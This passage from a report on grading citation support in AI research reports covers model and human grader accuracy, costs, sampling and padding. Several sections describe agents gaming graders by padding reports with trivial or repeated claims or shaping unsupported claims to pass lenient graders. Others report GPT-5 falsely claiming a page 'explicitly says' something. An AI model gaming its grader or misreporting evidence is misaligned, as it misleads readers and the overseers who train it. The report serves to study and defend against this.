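The models easily recognised citations that provided no evidence, but did much worse with claims that were slightly too broad, too narrow or only partly supported. A claim that is too narrow can be especially hard to spot because it sounds cautious. For example, a reduction found across all adults over 65 doesn't establish that the reduction was the same in women.

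Some models identified an error but treated it as acceptable. Qwen-3.6-Plus pointed out that a citation had "device learning" instead of "machine learning" and called it a minor typo. That is defensible if the grader is judging only support, since the intended meaning is clear. Claude Sonnet 5.5 calculated that a new dataset had 278 more annotations than an older one, then accepted a claim of 300 as a reasonable approximation. A rubric can prevent disagreement about rounding by specifying how much it allows.

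The criterion should also say whether a passage can support a claim by implication. In one example, the source described a training set for an "Intent Classifier", software that works out what a user wants, and the claim citing it was that the data included user questions. The annotators marked the citation correct because they judged that the source implied this. GPT-6.1-sol labelled it partial evidence because user questions were never mentioned in the source. Only three of the eight models agreed with the annotators.

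People also find the categories hard to apply. Pairs of annotators labeled two small samples of altered citations, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.763 on the first sample of 15 and 0.634 on the second sample of 49. An expert confirmed 83.3% of the labels they agreed on in the first sample and all of those in the second.

Liu and colleagues also report that the models could separate correct citations from incorrect ones with average F1 scores of 92% to 97%. These averages don't fit the paper's other figures. The models' F1 scores on correct citations alone were 78% to 86%, so even a perfect score on incorrect citations would give an average of at most 93%. The pass-or-fail scores are therefore not good evidence that a model can grade support reliably.

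Most of the errors in the dataset are also artificial, because annotators made them by altering correct citations. But Liu and colleagues found published examples of every kind of error except "other". In one, researchers justified holding three focus groups by citing papers that supposedly recommended that number. One of those papers recommended no number, and only counted how many groups other studies had used. Its authors later examined articles that cited their work and found that 50.7% of those they included had presented a description as advice.

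### How often medical journals misquote their sources

Reviews of medical journals give a human baseline for these errors. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) combined 28 studies that compared statements in articles with the sources they cited. A "quotation" here is any statement that cites a source, whether or not it uses the source's words. The review estimated that 25.4% of references had an error. Major errors, in which the source did not support the statement at all, affected 11.9% of references, and minor errors 11.5%.

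An early study in this field counted a strong claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome as a major error because the cited sources never mentioned the condition. It counted "42 patients" as a minor error because the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

Baethge and Jergas updated their estimate ten years later in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (2025), which combined 46 studies covering about 32,000 quotations. They found errors in 16.9% of the quotations, including major errors in 8.0%.

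The update calculated the error rate differently, so its lower figure does not mean that authors became more careful. Many of the older studies had divided the number of errors by the number of references, but articles cite each reference about 1.56 times on average. If an article has 100 references, cites them 156 times and makes 25 errors, the error rate is 25% per reference but 16% per quotation. The update divided by the number of quotations wherever possible and estimated that number for 22 studies that had not reported it. An earlier review by Mogull, *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, had taken a similar approach.

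When Baethge and Jergas recalculated their original 28 studies in this way, the error rate was 17.0%, almost the same as the 16.9% in the update. They found no improvement over about 40 years. The true rate could be higher, because the studies whose number of quotations had to be estimated averaged 12.7%, compared with 21.5% for the others.

People agreed less about small errors than large ones. The average kappa was 0.73 across the seven studies in the update that reported it. But one study in the original review measured minor errors separately, and its kappa for them was only 0.26.

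Many of these studies also count it as an error to cite a review article for a finding from an original trial, even if the review reports it correctly. Such secondary quotations made up 5.3% of the total. Unless the rubric requires the original source, a grader for an evidence-linked criterion would normally pass them because the cited page supports the claim.

Comparing the 16.9% with the 63% of Claude Opus 5's claims that lacked full support would be misleading, because the medical studies tested whether the cited source supported the statement, while Zhang and colleagues' grader read only the quotation. A closer comparison is with the 14.9% of the model's claims that still lacked full support after the search for missing evidence. Even that comparison doesn't show that the model cites as accurately as medical researchers, because it wrote short answers from a few sections chosen for it.

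The baseline is more useful for setting a pass mark. At these rates, an article with 50 quotations would contain about eight errors, four of them major. A rubric that allowed no citation errors would fail most published medical articles, so it makes sense to penalise major errors more heavily than minor ones.

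## How accurate human and model graders are

To measure a grader's accuracy, researchers need claims whose correct verdicts they already know. They might ask experts for these verdicts. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) also tested the experts, by hiding claims with known answers among the ones they were checking.

### Specialists and hidden test claims

The experts were PhD students with published work in fields such as public health and control theory. Each student wrote six research questions in their specialty and, after deep research agents produced reports on them, chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. They judged about 40 claims per report against the published literature, a broader task than checking the cited source. They had to pass the hidden tests to receive full payment.

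Of the 143 test claims, 120 were false. Huang and colleagues made these by taking real sentences from the reports and inserting the kinds of errors that agents had made in a pilot study. In one sentence, they swapped the findings of two papers on antibiotic resistance. In another, they changed "about one ARG per 1,000 bacterial cells" (an ARG is a resistance gene) to one in 300. In a third, they changed persistence from one of the factors linked to language learners' listening scores to the primary factor. The researchers only had to confirm that each change introduced an error, which is much easier than checking a claim from scratch. The true claims were narrow and had citations, such as a single statistic, and both a model and a person confirmed that the source supported them.

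Working alone, the specialists judged 87 of 143 claims correctly, or 60.8%. Rejecting every claim would have scored 84%, because 120 of the claims were false, though it would have got all 23 true ones wrong. The specialists were too trusting. They made 56 errors, and at most 23 of those could have been rejections of true claims, so they accepted at least 33 false ones.

An agent then checked the same claims. Whenever it disagreed with a specialist, it presented its evidence and the specialist decided whether to change the verdict. Accuracy rose to 80.4% after this round, then to 85.3% and 90.9% after two more rounds with stronger agents.

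The paper also breaks down how verdicts changed, and its figures match the first of these rounds. The specialists had made 56 mistakes, and the agent's evidence led them to correct 32. They kept their correct verdicts in 19 of the 23 cases where the agent wrongly challenged them. The agent was right on only about 73% of the claims, so the specialists did better with its help than either had done alone. But in 16 cases the agent had made the same mistake as the specialist, so there was no disagreement to review. The experiment had no comparison group that rechecked the claims without an agent, so some of the improvement may have come simply from looking again.

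### Gold labels can be wrong

If the specialists' first verdicts had become fixed "gold" labels (the verdicts a benchmark treats as correct), a grader would have lost marks for correctly rejecting some of the false claims. Huang and colleagues therefore store a reason with each label, let anyone with better evidence challenge it, and number each version of the benchmark.

Older datasets have the same problem. The team's checking agent, DeepFact-Eval, disagreed with 29 of 188 labels in SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims. In 12 of those cases, the evidence in the dataset didn't justify the label. For example, one claim labeled true is that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer. The cited abstract reports no convincing link for common variants of the gene, but also reports a rare mutation that may roughly double the odds of the disease.

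Huang and colleagues raised their estimate of the agent's accuracy on SciFact from 84.6% to 94.7% after reviewing the cases where it disagreed with the labels. They reviewed only those cases, so the estimate could only go up. Revising labels can also favor a grader that helped revise them. DeepFact-Eval scored 83.4% on the team's own benchmark, compared with 69.1% for the best rival, but it had proposed many of the revisions to that benchmark's labels. Anyone comparing graders should use one fixed version of the labels, preferably one that none of the graders helped to write.

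### Similar scores, opposite mistakes

Even with perfect labels, high accuracy may be weak evidence that a grader can detect fabricated citations. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) reports that its checking system, which includes a model grader, correctly judged 96% of 50 sampled citations. Only six of the 50 were fabricated, so accepting every citation would have been correct 88% of the time.

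Many studies therefore report F1, which ignores correct rejections. If a grader correctly accepts *TP* citations, wrongly accepts *FP* and wrongly rejects *FN*, then:

> F1 = 2 × *TP* / (2 × *TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) compared eight model graders by F1 score. They wrote a long report on 25 topics, planted errors in about 60% of its cited claims, and split it into 624 pairs of a claim and a source. For each pair, each grader decided whether the source was relevant and whether it supported the claim, making 1,248 decisions per grader.

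Cheaper graders were competitive with more expensive ones. GPT-5-mini, the third cheapest of the eight, had the highest F1 for relevance, at 0.908. On support, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest at 0.750 and GPT-OSS-120B lowest at 0.649, but the margins of error of all eight overlapped. Both top scorers were on the panel of six models that proposed the gold labels, although a person reviewed every label. On the 378 decisions where the panel disagreed and a person settled the answer, GPT-5-mini still led on relevance, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored below GPT-5.4-mini on support.

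Graders with similar F1 scores could make very different kinds of mistakes. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B had F1 scores of 0.671 and 0.649 for support, but GPT-5.4-mini rejected 18% of good citations (its false negative rate), while GPT-OSS-120B rejected 47%. The published figures also imply that GPT-5.4-mini accepted about 71 of the 509 unsupported claims, a false positive rate of about 14%, while GPT-OSS-120B accepted about 12, or about 2%.

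This matters when a grader's verdicts are used to train an agent. Suppose two invented graders each judge 100 supported and 100 unsupported claims:

| | Lenient grader | Strict grader |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims accepted | 95 | 68 |
| Unsupported claims accepted | 45 | 4 |
| False negative rate | 5% | 32% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 4% |
| F1 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

If training gives an agent a point for each claim the grader accepts, adding ten unsupported claims earns it an average of 4.5 points from the lenient grader and 0.4 from the strict one. Deducting a point for each rejected claim would turn the 4.5 points into a loss of one point, but the agent could still learn which kinds of unsupported claims the lenient grader usually accepts. The strict grader rejects about a third of the good claims, so the agent may learn to write fewer of them or to hedge.

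*DR Tulu* (2025) uses a model grader for part of the reward, giving 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. Leung and colleagues found that their graders erred mostly by being too strict, and rejected about 86% of even the subtlest planted errors. But they tested only one report, and its errors were deliberate. An agent in training keeps producing new claims, and some may pass because of weaknesses in the grader that the test didn't cover.

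Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, adjusted their grader's instructions until its scores for 120 reports came close to those of three experts. The average difference on factual support was 0.29 on a scale two points wide. They measured this on the same reports they had used to adjust the instructions, so the grader may do worse on new ones. Averages over a whole report can also hide mistakes, because a grader that accepts one bad citation and rejects one good one can still give the report the right average.

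### The right topic on the wrong page

In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) tested whether model graders can distinguish a passage that supports a claim from one that is merely on the same topic. Verma took genuine citations from court opinions and legal briefs, where lawyers often cite the exact page of a decision. In some, Verma replaced the cited case with an unrelated one, and in others changed only the page number. The graders could read the text of the cited page.

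Fourteen model configurations caught 93% to 100% of the citations to unrelated cases. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. Three legal analysts agreed with the intended labels 84% to 88% of the time on a small sample, so a few of the pages labeled wrong may have supported their claims. That could explain some of the misses, but probably not most.

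In one case, the claim quoted a court as saying that "statements must be analyzed in context", but the altered citation pointed to a page about competition between Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation and falsely said that the page "explicitly says" something similar. A lawyer who read only this explanation would have had little reason to doubt it. GPT-5 invented similar support in about two-thirds of its misses.

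Verma then told the graders to check for quoted words on the cited page and to judge support from that page alone. They were also not to write "expressly states" unless the words or a close paraphrase were there. These are the results for four models on court opinions:

| Model | Wrong pages caught, before | After | Valid citations rejected, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.4% | 66.2% | 11.2% | 22.7% |
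| GPT-5 | 55.5% | 68.8% | 11.6% | 16.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 51.5% | 4.1% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2% | 77.9% | 11.9% | 36.4% |

With the new instructions, the share of wrong-page citations caught rose for every model, by 10 to 28 percentage points in court opinions and 7 to 36 in briefs. But every model also rejected more valid citations. Suppose ten of a report's 100 citations pointed to the wrong page. Under the old instructions, GPT-4.1 would catch about four of them and reject ten valid citations. Under the new instructions, it would catch about seven and reject 20 valid citations.

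A simple text search would have caught some of these errors. When GPT-5 failed to notice that a claim containing a quotation cited the wrong page, the quoted words were absent from that page 92% of the time.

### Requiring the grader to quote its evidence

A grader that has to quote the passage behind its verdict can't simply assert that the source "explicitly says" something. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a test of whether a model's answers stay within a supplied document, compared seven sets of instructions for three model graders. One set has the grader label each sentence as supported, unsupported, contradictory or not in need of support. The grader must back a "supported" verdict with an excerpt from the document that fully establishes the sentence, and a "contradictory" verdict with an excerpt that contradicts it.

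When GPT-4o judged a whole answer at once, it accepted 94% of the inaccurate answers. Its overall accuracy was still 85%, because most of the answers were accurate. When it had to give excerpts, it accepted only 32% of the inaccurate answers, but it rejected 17% of the accurate ones, up from 1%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet became so strict that it rejected 35% of the accurate answers, and Jacovi and colleagues chose different instructions for it. The change can't be attributed to the excerpt rule alone, because the same instructions also told the graders to work sentence by sentence and be "very strict".

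The rule works best if software checks that the excerpts are real, because graders misquote too. *TenetBench* (2026), which uses a model grader to find breaches of professional ethics codes, checked the excerpts behind 1,343 of its verdicts. An exact search found 62% of them. Allowing for differences in formatting and for shortened or reordered quotations raised this to 94%. The other 85 excerpts did not occur in the text.

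Software can also check that a grader's verdict matches its own reading of the evidence. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), the grader marks whether each passage supports or refutes the claim and gives a confidence score. The program accepts a verdict of "supported" only if the grader marked at least one passage as supporting, with a confidence of 0.6 or more, and judged that the evidence covers the claim. Otherwise, the program changes the verdict to "not enough information".

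These checks do little to prevent wrongful rejections, because a grader can't quote a passage it believes is missing. FACTS Grounding therefore requires no excerpt when the grader marks a sentence unsupported. Another version of its instructions requires the closest passage instead, so a second reader at least knows where to start checking.

A real excerpt can also be a poor reason for a verdict, because a grader can cut a quotation short, as the agent did with the falls trial. A grader may also list all the evidence and then fail to use it. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined cases where graders gave a one-sided verdict on mixed evidence. In most of them, the grader had listed the opposing evidence before ruling against it.

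Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, measured how often verdicts based on verified quotations are right. In their system, models propose quotations for and against a claim, software confirms that the quotations are real, and another model judges what each one establishes. A fixed rule then produces the verdict, or none if no quotation qualifies. Across six combinations of models, 77% to 81% of the verdicts were correct. The smallest model, judging alone, was correct on 75% of the claims it decided. When the researchers removed the real evidence and left only passages written for other claims, the procedures they tested still reached verdicts on 7% to 14% of the claims.

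### Graders from different model families

Jacovi and colleagues found that models rated their own answers 3.23% higher on average than those of other models. To reduce this bias, FACTS Grounding averages the scores of three graders from different developers.

It is unclear whether graders from different developers make different mistakes. The eight graders that Leung and colleagues tested agreed with one another on 76.9% to 93.6% of decisions, and the pair that agreed most often, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 3.1 Pro, came from different developers. In their study of clinical guidelines, Zhang and colleagues found moderate to strong agreement between graders from OpenAI and DeepSeek, with kappas of 0.62 to 0.85 in the results for nine of the models.

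People also differ in how they grade. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared graders from three model families with two human annotators, who labelled separate samples. The graders agreed with one annotator on 90% to 95% of claims and with the other on 80% to 90%. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that the second annotator had accepted, apparently because it was stricter about overstatement.

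High overall agreement between graders can hide disagreement about the claims that matter most, the ones flagged as unsupported. Suppose two graders check 300 citations. One flags 20 as unsupported, the other flags 30, and only seven are on both lists. They agree on 264 of the 300 citations, or 88%, but they disagree on 36 of the 43 that at least one of them flagged. Agreement on the flags alone, calculated as twice the number of shared flags divided by the total number of flags, is 14/50, or 0.28.

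*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that three graders of different kinds scored 0.90 to 0.96 for agreement on which citations were supported, but only 0.27 to 0.30 on which to flag. Across five graders, the share of unsupported citations in the same set of answers ranged from about 3% to about 18%. Much of the higher figure came from false alarms, since the strictest grader had accepted only 25% of the supported claims in a test with human labels. Readers can therefore learn little from a published rate of unsupported citations unless they know which grader produced it.

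Having a model from another family review the evidence may not help either. When Pavlíček and colleagues replaced a Qwen auditor with one from Google's Gemma family, the share of correct verdicts fell from 79% to 77%. The Gemma auditor's mistakes were also no more independent of those made by a Qwen model judging alone than the Qwen auditor's had been.

Goo and colleagues argue that a majority vote doesn't solve the problem, because it still isn't checked against correct answers. They instead adjust a single grader using citations that people have labelled. The grader scores each citation from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be supported. To catch 90% of unsupported citations, they collect *n* citations labelled unsupported, sort their scores from lowest to highest, and use the score in position 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounded up, as the cutoff. With 99 examples, the cutoff is the 90th lowest score.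 They then flag every new citation that scores at or below the cutoff.

The method catches at least 90% of errors on average if the new errors resemble the labelled examples. When Goo and colleagues set the threshold using irrelevant passages from the same paper, which are easy to spot, it caught only 37% of the harder errors that people had labelled in SciFact. Anyone setting up a grader this way needs labelled examples of passages that are on the right topic but don't support the claim.

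## What claim-by-claim checking costs

Checking a report claim by claim takes four kinds of work, and the burden falls on different people. Whoever sets the task writes the criteria. The agent supplies links and locators, and its developer or user pays for the extra computing. The grader, or the reader if there is no grader, opens the sources and reads them. When graders disagree, someone with more time or expertise has to settle the matter. Reducing one kind of work often adds to another. For example, if an agent links to a long document without saying where to look, the grader has to search it.

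### Writing the criteria

*ResearchRubrics*, a benchmark with 101 tasks and 2,593 handwritten criteria, took 2,800 hours of work, or about 28 hours per task and 65 minutes per criterion. The hours also cover writing the tasks, so the criteria alone took less. One expert proposed a task and its criteria, a second worked through them with the first until they were satisfied, and a third made the final adjustments. These experts had strong technical backgrounds and chose familiar subjects, but they were not specialists in each one, and a rubric written by specialists such as cardiologists would probably cost more.

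Language models can write criteria for far less. In *DRBench Pro*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 write 44,102 criteria for 144 research questions. Their software started from a Wikipedia article, followed links for up to three steps, and turned each selected link into a criterion based on the text of the two pages it connected. The model calls cost $1,611, or less than four cents per criterion. The total cost was higher, because this figure covers only the 48 starting articles the team kept, out of 240.

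The cheap criteria test less. One of them, for a history of dungeon-exploration games, requires the report to mention that *Hack* moved to other computers and that some later versions used graphical tiles. These details are on Wikipedia, but no expert decided that the person asking needed to know them, and a report can meet the criterion without citing anything.

An evidence-linked criterion takes little effort to write because the same wording suits most reports. The criterion for the falls drug would need only small changes to work for a report on speed limits. Most of the effort goes into applying the criterion, because each new report has its own claims to check.

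### Supplying the links

Slobodkin and colleagues' *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024) describes a system that selects passages from its sources, groups them into a plan, and then writes each sentence from one group, so every sentence comes with its evidence attached. The system is slower and uses more computing than one that writes the text in a single step, because each stage needs its own call to the model.

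Precise links are easier to supply when the source is a table. In Hennigen and colleagues' *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (2023), a language model summarises a basketball game but writes placeholders instead of numbers. Software fills in each placeholder from the game's statistics, so every number can be traced to a specific statistic. Three of the researchers checked the placeholders in 20 summaries per model and found that more than 99% pointed to the right statistic. Searching finished summaries for matching numbers identified the right statistic only 35% to 46% of the time. However, the summaries with placeholders were generally somewhat worse than ordinary ones, and some placeholders failed to display.

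Agents that don't trace each claim to its source leave that work to the reader. *DRBench Pro* reproduces a report on dungeon games by OpenAI's o3 Deep Research, with citations throughout. The report's 31 references cite only three articles, and none gives a section or a quotation. A reader checking it would have to search the same long articles again and again.

### Opening and reading the sources

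People take a long time to grade a research report. In *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a benchmark of financial reports, one report took each annotator tens of hours.

In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) audited the records of 20 research tasks, including the agents' plans and intermediate notes. Each record contained about 155 actions and 286 claims, for a total of roughly 8,800 items across all 20 tasks. Annotators spent 10 to 20 seconds on each item, or 25 to 50 hours per pass. Two people worked through the records independently, and the team repeated the procedure three times while improving its automated checker. The work therefore probably took 150 to 300 hours, plus the time spent discussing disagreements.

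Ten to 20 seconds is too low an estimate for checking a citation, because the annotators were doing a different task. They checked whether software had copied and split the records correctly, whether the agents' actions matched the request, and whether earlier errors had caused later ones, but not whether a source supported a claim. Checking a 200-claim report would take 50 minutes at 15 seconds per claim and almost 17 hours at five minutes per claim.

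Model graders are much cheaper. In 2023, Min and colleagues estimated the cost of human checking for FActScore at about $4 per short biography. In 2024, SAFE brought the price of checking an answer down to about 19 cents. More recent prices for full research reports come from *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), *DEER* and *DRBench Pro*:

| Scheme | What the model grader reads | Price per report |
|---|---|---|
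| *DeepResearch Bench*, 2025 | The report and a reference report | $0.13 |
| *DEER*, 2025 | The report and the sources it cites | $0.50–$1.00 |
| *DRBench Pro*, 2026 | The report only | $0.27 |

Only *DEER*'s price includes opening the sources, and it also covers grading the report's reasoning and style. Even at a dollar per report, grading costs less than the $2.13 that o3 Deep Research cost to write each report in *DRBench Pro*. But DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote reports for just over a cent each, so grading one cost about 22 times as much as writing it. The cost of grading matters in training, when a developer may need to grade many thousands of reports.

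Checking claims from the same source together saves most of the money. When *DEER*'s grader checked claims one at a time, it cost $12.84 per thousand claims. Grouping up to 20 claims from the same source reduced this to $3.46, and the F1 score rose from 87.3 to 91.6. Showing the grader only the most relevant passages cut the cost further, to $0.95, but the F1 score fell back to 87.3. For a report with 200 claims, the three methods would cost about $2.57, $0.69 and $0.19. A report that cited a different page for every claim would gain nothing from grouping.

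Zhan and colleagues save money by giving each claim to a small model first. If that model is more than 99% confident that the evidence supports the claim, the claim passes. Otherwise a larger model decides. In two tests, the small model settled about 40% of the claims, and overall accuracy was slightly higher than when the larger model judged every claim.

### Settling disputes

To test their model grader, Huang and colleagues needed reliable human verdicts on whether 12 reports met *DRBench Pro*'s criteria. Two annotators each judged all 3,695 report-criterion pairs, and a third settled disagreements by checking the relevant passages. The annotators agreed well (a kappa of 0.841) and only had to read the reports, but the work still took at least 7,390 judgments.

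Even if a grader is inexpensive to run, people can spend hours reviewing its rejections. In a report with 100 citations, ten of them to wrong pages, GPT-4.1 would reject about 27 citations under Verma's stricter instructions, and only seven of those rejections would be right. At five minutes per rejection, a person would need about two and a quarter hours to confirm those seven errors. Under the original instructions, the review would take about 70 minutes, but six of the wrong pages would get through.

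A rubric can move some of the checking back to the agent. Wikipedia places the burden of proof on whoever adds the material, and a grader could do the same by returning each rejected claim once and asking for a better quotation. A person would then review only the claims that failed twice. At this stage, the rubric should let the agent reword a claim only if it also corrects the report, because otherwise the reader will still see the original mistake.

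### Whether precise locators save time

Slobodkin and colleagues timed people as they checked whether cited text fully supported what a model had written. With citations to whole documents, a check took an average of 47 seconds for news summaries and 59 seconds for answers to questions. With citations to short passages, the times fell to 22 and 35 seconds.

The shorter citations did not always contain enough evidence. The share of sentences with full support rose from 87.6% to 94.4% for the answers but fell from 89.3% to 79.9% for the news summaries. About 42% of the sentences that failed had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same source sentence or the one next to it. A locator should therefore take the reader to the passage but leave the surrounding text visible.

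Hennigen and colleagues tested whether locators also help people find mistakes. They asked 60 people to judge whether basketball summaries matched tables of statistics. Some summaries contained one slightly altered number. For half of the summaries each person read, moving the mouse over a number showed where it came from.

People reached a decision 20% faster with the locators and felt 5% more confident in their answers, but they were no better at finding the errors. The time saved is useful to a grader who has to check hundreds of claims, but the extra confidence is less welcome because accuracy did not improve.

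### Links that readers do not open

A locator saves time only for people who use it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. Depending on their group, participants saw no citations, one or five, and the links were either relevant to the answer or taken at random from other people's questions.

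Participants checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 cited answers, or 9.8%. A check meant moving the mouse over a citation to see the web address, so this figure overstates how much they read. Answers with citations still earned significantly more trust, and one citation raised trust about as much as five. Since checks were so rare, most of the extra trust probably came from links participants had not examined.

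The evidence that irrelevant links raise trust is weaker. According to the paper's abstract, they did, but the direct comparison in the text covers only answers whose random citations participants had checked. Those answers scored 7.55, against 7.73 for answers with no citations, and the difference was not significant. People who checked citations tended to trust the answers less, but they may have checked because they already distrusted them.

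*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) also reports little checking. People hovered over or clicked references less than 25% of the time on every service tested. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction remained high even with services whose references were less accurate.

Readers may not notice invalid references even when they pay more attention. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) found that people given references spent more time on their first task and clicked more, but it found no significant drop in trust when the answer to that task contained invalid references.

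A health service deciding whether to fund a drug has more reason to open a report's sources than someone testing a chatbot does, but a developer should not rely on readers to find bad citations. If links make a report more persuasive even when nobody opens them, someone should check them before the report reaches its reader.

### Checking a sample

A grader who cannot afford to check every claim can check some of them. Suppose a report makes 200 claims, 20 of them are unsupported, and the grader picks 20 at random. The chance that the first claim picked has support is 180/200. If it does, the chance for the second is 179/199, and so on. The grader therefore finds at least one unsupported claim with a probability of:

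> 1 − (180/200 × 179/199 × … × 161/181) ≈ 0.89

If the report has only one unsupported claim, and the health service's decision on whether to fund the drug depends on it, the grader's chance of finding that claim by checking 20 of the 200 claims drops to 10%. To have a 90% chance, the grader would need to check 180.

Even when every claim in a sample is supported, many of the others may not be. If 27 of the 200 claims were unsupported, a random sample of 20 would include none of them about one time in twenty.

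Random samples work better for comparing agents across many reports, because individual misses matter less to an average. In *CompareDR*, for example, adding a seventh agent to a set of six meant comparing its reports with those of all six on each of 40 questions. Using two randomly chosen opponents per question instead cut the estimated computing for the new agent by 64% and changed its total score by an average of only about 0.3 points out of 100.

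For a single report, it makes sense to concentrate on the claims that matter most. Suppose the grader identifies ten claims on which the recommendation depends, checks all of them, and picks another ten at random from the remaining 190. The sample will then include any decisive error among the first ten. But the grader is less likely to notice widespread carelessness. If all 20 unsupported claims are among the other 190, the chance of picking at least one falls from 89% to 68%.

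This kind of risk-weighted sample also needs a weighted estimate of how many claims are unsupported. Suppose a report has 200 claims, and the grader checks ten important ones and a random ten of the other 190. If three of the important claims and one of the random claims fail, the grader should count the three failures and apply the one-in-ten failure rate to the other 190 claims. That gives 3 + 19 = 22 unsupported claims, or 11% of the report. Dividing the four failures by the 20 checks would give 20%, which is too high because important claims make up half the sample but only 5% of the report. The grader should report the three important failures separately, because they could overturn the recommendation even if the rest of the report were perfect.

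Either kind of sample can be hidden from the agent until it has submitted the report. Otherwise, the agent could find good sources for the selected claims and neglect the rest. Secrecy matters less for the important claims, because the purpose of checking them is to make the agent take care over them. But the grader should choose them independently, since an agent could leave a weak premise off its own list.

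Hiding which claims will be checked is not enough to discourage unsupported ones if the penalty is small. If every claim earns one point unless the grader checks it and finds it unsupported, and the grader checks one claim in ten, an unsupported claim still earns 0.9 points on average. To remove the agent's average gain from adding such claims, the grader would have to deduct nine points for each one it catches. With a penalty that large, a person should confirm each failure before it affects the score, which adds to the work of settling disputes.

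### Checking what could change the score

*CompareDR* uses a different rule to choose which claims to check. Its model grader first gives the report a provisional score from 1 to 5 on each criterion without opening any sources. It can then request one narrow outside check per criterion, but only if the result could materially change the score. The grader must identify the uncertain fact and explain how it affects the score. For each criterion about evidence, the grader must request one representative check whenever the report contains a suitable claim.

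The software opens the links in the relevant paragraph and searches further if necessary. A report on removing alcohol from wine gave operating temperatures for a machine called a spinning cone column, but the cited study described a different process under different conditions, so the score for evidence fell from 4 to 3. In a report on monitoring software, the score rose from 4 to 5 after documentation confirmed a technical explanation that the grader had doubted.

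These checks used about 108 million of the 688 million tokens recorded in the main evaluation of 360 reports, or 16%. They did not improve the grader's overall agreement with human preferences, which was 69 of 80 pairs of reports with or without them. That test may understate the checks' value, because the human reviewer did not receive their results and might well have preferred a report with a bad citation that only a check would reveal.

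The checks also introduced some errors. An audit found cases where the grader had confused publication years or lowered a score because it could not access a source, although its instructions said that this did not prove a claim false.

The larger weakness is that a claim is checked only if it looks doubtful to the grader. A wrong but plausible number, like the 30% fall in injuries that should have been 13%, may go unchecked. A grader using this rule should therefore also check a few claims at random.

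## Raising the score through the choice of claims and citations

Suppose a report's sources support 30 of its 40 claims, so it scores 75%. If the agent adds 40 trivial claims, each with a citation that supports it, 70 of 80 claims pass and the score rises to 87.5%. Adding 160 instead would raise it to 95%. A grader could check every new citation and find nothing wrong, but the ten unsupported claims are still in the report, and the reader has to search through more text to find them.

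F1@K doesn't discourage padding, because it ignores relevance. Counting unsupported claims instead of calculating their share would remove the benefit of padding, since the report has ten unsupported claims with or without it. But a count favours reports that say very little, such as a falls-drug report that never mentions price.

### Repeated and obvious claims

FActScore measures only precision, so padding can easily raise it. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *CORE* that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times. They tested padding with obvious facts and padding with repetitions of the same fact. They wrote a few biographies of each kind by hand, had the small open model Mistral-7B produce more in the same style, and used these to train models to pad when asked for an ordinary biography.

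Core, their remedy, selects which claims count before the grader checks them. These are the scores for Mistral-7B's biographies:

| Kind of biography | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Obvious facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |

GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, scored 82.2% after learning to state obvious facts, well above the score for Mistral-7B's ordinary biographies. Core reduced GPT-2's score to 0.68%. GPT-2 did worse at repetition, scoring 35.4% without Core, probably because a model has to know at least one fact about a person before it can repeat it.

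Padding can also hide errors. Jiang and colleagues took ordinary biographies, made about half of the supported claims false, and appended obvious or repetitive sentences. With enough padding, the falsified biographies scored higher than the originals on FActScore, but they never did with Core.

Core uses one language model to judge whether any claim follows from another. If "Michael Collins was a pilot" follows from "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11", only one of the two can count. Core then gives each claim a weight and chooses the permitted set with the highest total. The weight depends on how surprising the claim is to someone who knows only obvious things about the subject:

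> *w*(*c*) = −log *P*(*c* | *h*)

Here *c* is the claim, *h* is an obvious statement such as "Biden is a person", and *P* is a model's estimate of how likely the claim is, given that statement. If there are several obvious statements, Core uses the one that gives the lowest weight. Suppose the model's estimate is 0.99 for "Biden is a human" and 0.001 for the claim about Collins's role on Apollo 11. With natural logarithms, the weights are about 0.01 and 6.9. Subtracting a small constant from every weight makes the weight of the Biden claim negative, so Core leaves that claim out.

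The weights also stop a model from raising its score by listing every possibility. If a text says that a coin landed both heads and tails, a grader that splits the sentence would accept one half and give the text 50%. Core keeps the combined claim because it is less likely than it would be if its halves were independent, so the text scores zero.

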